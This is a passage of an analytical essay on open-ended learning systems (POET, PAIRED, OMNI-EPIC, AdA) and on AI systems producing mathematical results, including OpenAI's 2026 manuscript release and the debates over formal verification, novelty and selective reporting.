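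Both tests favour POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course that someone else picks. The second test also gave the comparison method as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. That total leaves out POET's training on all its other courses, although no one could have known in advance which line would succeed. The results are therefore good evidence that varied practice reaches skills that direct training misses, but they don't show that POET reaches them with less computation. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

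The hard courses were possible settings of the eight numbers from the beginning, and POET found a way to learn them. Similarly, self-play made good games of Go likely, although random play could in theory have produced them.

### A richer terrain

The eight numbers that describe a course have upper limits, so POET must eventually run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces the numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Changing the network's values reshapes the ground, and adding nodes and connections allows finer detail. The first terrains are flat or sloping, and later ones can be rough and jagged.

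This encoding made it harder to recognise a new course. POET could measure how far apart two courses were by comparing their eight numbers, but two different networks may draw nearly the same ground. Enhanced POET instead compares how the walkers rank on each course. It tries all current and past walkers on a course and treats very low scores as equal failures and very high ones as equal successes. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.

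Suppose three walkers are compared, and the third lifts one leg high. On flat ground this wastes energy, so the walkers rank first, second and third, which gives the values (0.5, 0, −0.5). On a course full of stumps the high step helps, so the order reverses and the values are (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A gentle slope that leaves the order unchanged is at distance zero from flat ground, however different it looks. A course's novelty is its average distance from the five courses most similar to it.

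This measure does not depend on stumps or gaps, so it could work in almost any setting where several learners can attempt the same task. When Wang and colleagues tested it with the old eight-number encoding, it produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-made measure had, but needed 82 per cent more training. They offset part of this increase with a stricter transfer rule, which required a visiting walker to beat the best of the resident's last five test scores and by itself reduced training by about a fifth.

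Wang and colleagues measured progress by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts only if it was neither too hard nor too easy when tested against every walker the run had produced so far, and if POET later solved it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while Enhanced POET's was still rising after 60,000. Its growth slowed in the second half, which they attribute to harder courses taking longer to learn.

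Enhanced POET differs from the original in its encoding, its novelty measure and its transfer rule, so we can't tell from the counts alone which change caused the improvement. But with the old encoding, neither the new measure nor the new rule had made the courses more varied or more difficult. The new encoding is therefore the most likely reason that the enhanced version kept producing new courses.

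The researchers also repeated the test of direct training on 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They used evolution strategies and a second standard algorithm, and tried raising the ground gradually from flat to full height. These methods solved many of the early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

In theory the new encoding can draw any ground profile, but it gives each position exactly one height. It cannot describe a tunnel, an overhanging rock or a moving platform. Wang and colleagues expect even this encoding to run out of new courses eventually, because there is a limit to what the walker can physically cross.

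### Rewarding the generator for regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points are numbers that its designers chose for one kind of walker. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced such limits with a comparison between two learners. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. A generator builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then obstacles one at a time. The protagonist, which is the learner the researchers want to improve, tries to reach the goal. So does a second learner, the antagonist. The generator's reward is the protagonist's regret:

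regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

In practice, the generator's score is the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. If the generator walls off the goal, both learners score zero and so does the generator. If the maze is trivial, both learners do well and the generator again scores close to zero. A maze on which the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.1 gives the generator 0.7. Because reaching the goal sooner earns a higher score, the generator gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the generator has to build a harder one.

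Dennis and colleagues compared this method with random mazes and with a generator that was rewarded whenever the learner did badly. Such a generator can earn its reward by making the goal unreachable. They then tested the learners on two difficult layouts that people had designed.

| Source of the training mazes | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Generator rewarded for regret | 40% | 18% |
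| Generator rewarded for the learner's failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

Each figure pools ten attempts by each of five separately trained learners. The 18 per cent is nine successes out of 50, and one learner could have produced all nine. PAIRED did best on both layouts, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium where the antagonist and the generator, acting together, cannot increase the protagonist's regret. They concede that training several networks against each other may never reach such an equilibrium. Even if it does, the worst case covers only the environments that the generator can build, and the developer decides which features the generator may vary.

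### A very large family of games

Researchers can also design a huge space of tasks by hand and let a program choose among them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates both the landscape and the rules of multiplayer games. The researchers trained successive populations of agents by reinforcement learning, and each new population began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. No agent saw a human demonstration. The final agents could play a wide range of games they had not trained on.

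A later agent, AdA, trained in a second version of this world with 25 billion possible tasks. Training prioritized the tasks from which AdA seemed likely to learn most, and AdA learned to handle a widening range of unfamiliar ones. But Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, report that its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of AdA's network, since increasing either had helped AdA handle more environments.

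The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a learner will keep improving. Moving a wall by a metre creates another task but may require no new skill. Such a task would score almost nothing on Enhanced POET's ranking measure.

### Environments written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write each environment as a Python program. The program defines the objects, how they move, the reward and when an attempt ends. With the same ball and moving target, one program could reward a robot for hitting the target and another could penalise it for touching the target.

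The system keeps an archive of tasks that its robots have learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, finds the tasks most similar to it, and prompts the language model for a new task that is interesting and not too hard. The model describes the task in words, then turns the description into code, with up to five chances to fix errors that prevent the code from running. The system then prompts a language model to judge whether the task is interestingly different from similar ones in the archive. If it is, a robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the network that learned the most similar earlier task. Separate code, also written by the language model, checks whether the robot succeeded. If the robot failed, the model can simplify the task or change its reward.

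*OMNI* (2023), which this system builds on, explains why a language model is used as the judge. A world with endless possible tasks contains endless dull ones, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different spots. A robot may be able to learn them all, so a test of difficulty won't remove them. Researchers have struggled to define "interesting" in a formula, but a model trained on human writing has learned much of what people mean by it.

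The widest range of tasks came from a run of 200 rounds. The three starting tasks contained no moving objects, yet the language model went on to propose moving platforms, buttons, levers and deliveries between rooms. To save time, Faldor and colleagues trained no robot in this run and assumed that one would learn every task, so the run doesn't show which tasks a robot could master.

Five shorter runs did train robots. In the run described in most detail, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed six. A robot that could cross a bridge with moving segments went on to cross one that also had gaps. After another robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The count of 16 may be somewhat too high, because 50 people who judged whether robots had succeeded agreed with the automatic check only 72.7 per cent of the time.

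Faldor and colleagues also found that the proposals became less varied when they removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks. They ran each version only three times, so even if every run of one version scored above every run of another, that would happen by chance one time in 20. In a second comparison, with five runs that included training, they counted the tasks that were new, solved and interesting. A language model decided which tasks were interesting, which favors the version that had already used such a judge to select its tasks.

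### What people fixed in advance

| System | What the generator can vary | Physics | Body | Which tasks it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Eight numbers, each with an upper limit | Two-dimensional walking simulator | Two-legged walker | Scores from 50 to 300, most novel first |
| Enhanced POET | The height of the ground at each position | Same simulator | Same walker | Neither too hard nor too easy, with novelty judged by rankings |
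| PAIRED's mazes | Positions of the start, goal and obstacles | Movement on a grid | Agent that sees only nearby squares | Those with high regret |
| AdA | Landscapes and games from a designed family | Three-dimensional simulator | Simulated player | Those with high learning potential |
| OMNI-EPIC | Python code for one simulator | PyBullet, a standard physics simulator | Wheeled robot with six actions | Those that a language model finds interesting |

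People also chose the learning algorithms, and in every system except OMNI-EPIC they wrote the reward or the family of goals.

On this evidence, the generators explore a domain rather than transform it. POET can make a stump taller, but it can't invent a ladder, because none of the eight numbers in its encoding represents one. When the original version ran short of new courses, it couldn't improve that encoding itself, so researchers did. In Wiggins's terms, POET improved its technique (T), while people changed the rules of the space (R), as they did when they wrote new chess variants for AlphaZero.

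That argument treats the generator and the learner as one system. A walker in POET has no control over the encoding. For the walker, the terrain determines what is possible, and it changes repeatedly without a person choosing any particular course. In OMNI-EPIC, the definition of success changes too. A language model writes the reward code, and the robot can't edit it. One part of the system can therefore transform the world in which another part learns, while both remain inside a space that people defined.

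The encoding determines how much that outer space excludes. Clune, one of OMNI-EPIC's creators, uses the term "Darwin Complete" for a system that could generate any possible learning environment. Faldor and colleagues say that OMNI-EPIC does not yet qualify because its programs must run in PyBullet. If the language model could also install other simulators or write new ones, it could in principle generate almost any task that a computer can simulate. Knowing the fixed encoding would then be of little help in predicting which tasks the system will find, as with the programs for a universal Turing machine.

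In 2024, Hughes and colleagues suggested another way to loosen the limits, which is to train the learner in a learned world model instead of a programmed simulator. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Such networks can learn from video, so nobody has to write down the laws of motion. But the learner's world would then depend on what people chose to record, and the network's mistakes would become part of that world's physics.

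When an encoding can express almost any task, the choice of tasks matters more than the encoding. In OMNI-EPIC, language models trained on human text choose the tasks. The robots learn without human demonstrations, but human data still influences both the proposed tasks and E, the standard used to decide which tasks are worth learning.

This could be a serious restriction. A judge that had learned from what poker experts wrote before Libratus might have rejected a task built around enormous bets. Faldor and colleagues hope that a language model could judge tasks beyond the range of human data once it has a growing archive of discoveries to consult, but they leave this for future research. They searched online for the present system's tasks and did not find them, but they can't rule out that the tasks resemble some in the model's training data.

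Enhanced POET's ranking measure, which uses no human data, could probably replace the language model as the judge in OMNI-EPIC, since all the robots share one body and can attempt each other's tasks. However, it would give a high score to any task that changes how the robots rank, including one with a trivial change that happens to suit one of them. None of these studies compares the two kinds of judge with the same code-writing generator. Such an experiment would show whether human taste mostly narrows the search or mostly keeps it from wasting time.

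### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness without reference to a task space. An observer watches a system produce a series of artefacts, which may be obstacle courses, agents or scientific papers. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

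- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

The first condition, novelty, requires that an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later. The second, learnability, requires that seeing more of the series always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random static fails the novelty test because, once the observer knows how the static behaves, nothing later is more surprising. A television that jumps between unrelated channels may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability test because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

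Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count the series of policies that AlphaGo produced in training as open-ended for expert players, who can learn from its games but keep losing to later versions. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in them, and an average player would eventually find the moves too strange to learn from. The observer's measure of error also determines which features of an artefact matter, so under this definition the observer determines what is interesting, much as a language model does in OMNI-EPIC.

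Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't separate exploration from transformation either. AlphaGo counts as open-ended even though the rules of Go never changed. The size of the space matters only in the very long run. If a system picks from a finite list of fully specified tasks, the error of a fixed prediction can take at most as many values as there are tasks, so it cannot keep rising forever. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system open-ended up to a certain time, which for AdA is about a month.

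The novelty condition also sets no minimum for each increase. Errors that follow 1 − 1/T (0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and so on) rise forever without reaching 1, but an observer would soon stop noticing the increases. No experiment can confirm that a system will meet the condition forever, because a count that is still rising after 60,000 rounds may level off in the next 10,000.

A system can also satisfy both conditions and still miss large parts of its space. Hughes and colleagues cite the attacks on self-taught Go programs. Such a program can keep surprising experts yet still lose to a simple strategy that an amateur can learn.

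## Observed results in mathematics and algorithm design

A Go program cannot add a new kind of stone, but a mathematician can add a new kind of object by defining it, without changing any axioms. A definition names something the existing vocabulary can already describe, as when "prime" replaces "a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide". Logicians require that anyone can replace the new word with its definition, so a definition never makes an unprovable statement in the old vocabulary provable. If the axioms and the rules of inference are Wiggins's R, then everything mathematicians do under those axioms is exploration.

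That conclusion is hard to accept, because it also covers du Sautoy's example of transformation. In the 1830s, William Rowan Hamilton defined complex numbers as pairs of ordinary ones, with the rule

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

When complex numbers are defined as pairs of real numbers, the pair (0, 1) times itself is (−1, 0), which represents −1. This construction requires no axioms beyond those of modern set theory. The square root of −1 was therefore inside the space that those axioms define, although sixteenth-century mathematicians did not accept it as a number.

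Definitions also affect what anyone can find in practice. Suppose a mathematician makes 30 definitions and each one after the first uses the previous one twice. The last one, written out in full, would contain about 537 million copies of the first. No person or program would find a theorem in that form, but with the definitions the theorem might fit on one line.

In Wiggins's terms, a good definition improves the technique, T. Other people can also use it because it is written down, unlike a change in a network's weights. For example, Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy used Bouton's nim-sum in the 1930s to analyse a class of games besides Nim. A reasonable test of whether a machine has changed mathematics is whether it has introduced a concept that others use on their own problems.

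### Five systems, from no human examples to a language model

Google DeepMind built four of the systems in the table, and Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built Minimo.

| System | Human examples in training | Verifier | What it can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | None | Exact arithmetic | Methods for multiplying matrices |
| Minimo (2024) | None | A proof checker | Statements and proofs in a fixed vocabulary |
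| DiscoRL (2025) | None | Scores in video games | A learning rule, in the form of a network |
| AlphaProof (2025) | Text, code, proofs and about a million problems | Lean, a proof checker | Proofs in Lean |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | The text behind its language models | A scoring program from the user | Computer programs |

AlphaTensor turned matrix multiplication into a single-player game. Multiplying two 2×2 grids of numbers takes eight multiplications by the school method, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. AlphaTensor's input is a three-dimensional table in which entry (i, j, k) is 1 if the product of the first grid's i-th number and the second grid's j-th number belongs in the k-th number of the answer, and 0 otherwise. A move consists of three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts uᵢvⱼwₖ from each entry (i, j, k). Each move corresponds to one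 multiplication, so a game that reaches all zeros in 47 moves, for example, gives a correct method with 47 multiplications. The program lost a point for every move, which favored methods with fewer multiplications.

AlphaTensor used the learning and search methods of AlphaZero. It trained on its own games and on artificial ones, which were made by picking lists of numbers at random and adding up their products to get a table with a known solution. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 49 multiplications if Strassen's method is used twice. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor also set records for several other sizes. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had modified its method for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic and saved one more multiplication. AlphaTensor could find particular methods like these, but it had no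 way to state a general idea about why shorter methods exist.

Minimo starts with a neural network with random weights and the axioms of a small field such as arithmetic, propositional logic or group theory. It writes conjectures, under constraints that keep them well-formed, and searches for their proofs. A failed search often proves other statements along the way, and the system keeps these as training examples. It also learns to propose statements that are provable but currently hard for it. Over five rounds, its conjectures became harder, and it got better at proving human-written theorems it had never trained on. These theorems were elementary, and Minimo could not define new terms, so its conjectures used only the vocabulary of its axioms.

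Researchers designing learning algorithms usually write the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes in its network. In DiscoRL, a second network sets the targets that the agent learns towards, including targets for some predictions with no assigned meaning. This second network was trained on the experience of many agents playing 57 Atari games and adjusted to raise their scores. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on those games and several leading methods on games not used in its discovery.

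The researchers found that the unassigned predictions contained information about large rewards ahead and about how varied the agent's behaviour would become. Among the three systems without human examples, this comes closest to a new concept, because no person chose those quantities. But the quantities exist only as numbers in a network, so other researchers can run the rule without learning how to define them.

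AlphaProof had much more human help. After training on text, code and human-written proofs, it went through reinforcement learning with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model had translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements for it to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. People had chosen the problems and translated them into Lean, and AlphaProof practised on variations of the hard ones for up to three days.

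The user gives AlphaEvolve a program and a way of scoring it. Language models suggest changes, the scoring program runs each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a broader trial by Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. It also did better when the prompts contained encouragement such as "You can do this", an effect that presumably comes from the human text used to train the language models.

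The work on 4×4 grids allows a rough comparison. AlphaTensor did not beat 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, while AlphaEvolve beat that number using complex numbers. However, AlphaEvolve came three years later and searched for programs that would find a method, whereas AlphaTensor built the method move by move. The human text used to train AlphaEvolve's language models is only one of several possible reasons for its better result.

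### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Like the company's earlier models, it was presumably trained first on a vast amount of human text. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

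Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI's model settled only 78 of the problems with a counterexample, so it did more than search for exceptions.

The most admired result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a narrowing region at the edge of the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The new paper rules out every zero with a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

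Lean has checked only some of the proofs, and the counts vary. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42 per cent of the main results, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of 372 problems (34 per cent). Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* mentions 300 results. That would be about 42 per cent of 722, which matches Infobae's figure, so some writers may be counting manuscripts and others problems.

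OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October it had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked.

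### What a formal check leaves open

Lean accepts a proof or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. But a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. This is fairly easy for the zeta result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Other results are harder to assess. One famous question is whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The model's answer depends on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed.

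A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, shows how much a proof's significance can depend on the exact statement it proves. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University blog, quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes proofs that a sequence of approximations has some limit unless they also establish what the limit is like. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this excluded kind. If so, the prize question would still be open even if all the Lean code were correct.

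The Lean code can also differ from the written proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. Either way, anyone learning the idea from the paper is studying an argument that Lean did not check.

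Formal checking is getting faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November the company said it could do so in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, has since formalised the classification of the finite simple groups, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians may therefore soon know which of OpenAI's proofs are correct, but may take much longer to learn which contain ideas worth keeping.

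### Proofs or concepts

Specialists who have examined the new proofs mostly find familiar ideas in new combinations. Scientific American reports that the main step in one proof by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In another case, a model proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in other fields probably collectively knew.

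In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity, and human data made it possible. A learner starting from axioms would have had to invent both ideas before combining them. Calling the results combinational doesn't belittle them, since du Sautoy describes Perelman's proof in much the same way.

The zeta paper has a better claim to novelty. It contains a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers that remain after removing those with certain factors. However, the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up paper within days, and four other manuscripts in the release cite the result. This counts as uptake, but mathematicians can cite such a theorem simply because it removes an assumption from their own work. The sieve would pass the test if mathematicians started using it on problems unrelated to the zeta function.

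Earlier, in May, a model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has "already inspired further developments". eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician's praise for "original ingenious ideas" and adds that his colleague Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. These accounts are good evidence that the proof was original, but they don't identify a concept from it that is now used elsewhere.

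The model may also have chosen some of its own questions. Some problems were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them; OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked (Infobae). Choosing a fruitful question comes closer to introducing a concept than proving a given statement does. Minimo also chooses its own questions, at a far more elementary level.

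Many mathematicians consider new concepts the purpose of mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that AI companies might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter, according to Hindustan Times. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the Columbia blog, finds few new ideas in the Yang–Mills material.

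As of late November 2026, none of these systems seems to have introduced a concept that mathematicians have widely adopted. The five older systems had little opportunity to do so because they were limited in what they could write. OpenAI's model can write definitions, but its manuscripts are less than two months old, which may be too soon for wide adoption. More than 30 years passed between Bouton's paper and the work of Sprague and Grundy.

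### Human data and selective reporting

The most novel published results in mathematics come from the systems with the most human data. AlphaTensor's methods were new to everyone, but no published result from a system without human examples is as novel as the zeta result. Human data therefore doesn't prevent a system from producing mathematical results that are historically new. It is harder to say whether the data helped, because the systems with more of it are also newer and larger, used more computing power, and could write whole arguments instead of lists of numbers. Nobody has tested a self-taught system of similar size on the same problems.

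The developers also decide which results outsiders see. OpenAI called the ten results it published in August a "selection", and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had tried. A model with a one per cent chance of solving each problem would solve about 40 out of 4,000, four times as many as OpenAI published.

The October release was more open. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, roughly 9 per cent. It claims full solutions to about 6 per cent. But it has not identified the problems the model failed to solve, and Sutherland wants it to publish them. If the model mostly solved problems that yielded to known methods and failed on those that seemed to need a new concept, that would be strong evidence that it explores. If its failures were scattered, the case for exploration would be weaker.

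OpenAI has released the prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell whether a person suggested the approach for most of the others. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

Researchers also select their evidence. Dharna and colleagues argue that reward-driven learning creates new knowledge, but they rely on 26 anecdotes collected because the outcomes were surprising. These anecdotes can show that surprises happen, but not how often, or whether learners without human data produce more of them.

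First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, avoided part of this problem. Outside mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company tried all ten with an internal model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, the model probably solved at least five, and OpenAI withdrew its claim to a sixth. Because other people chose the problems, the model's failures count as well as its successes. A similar challenge could ask for definitions instead of proofs, and judge each one by whether it helps mathematicians solve problems the model never saw.
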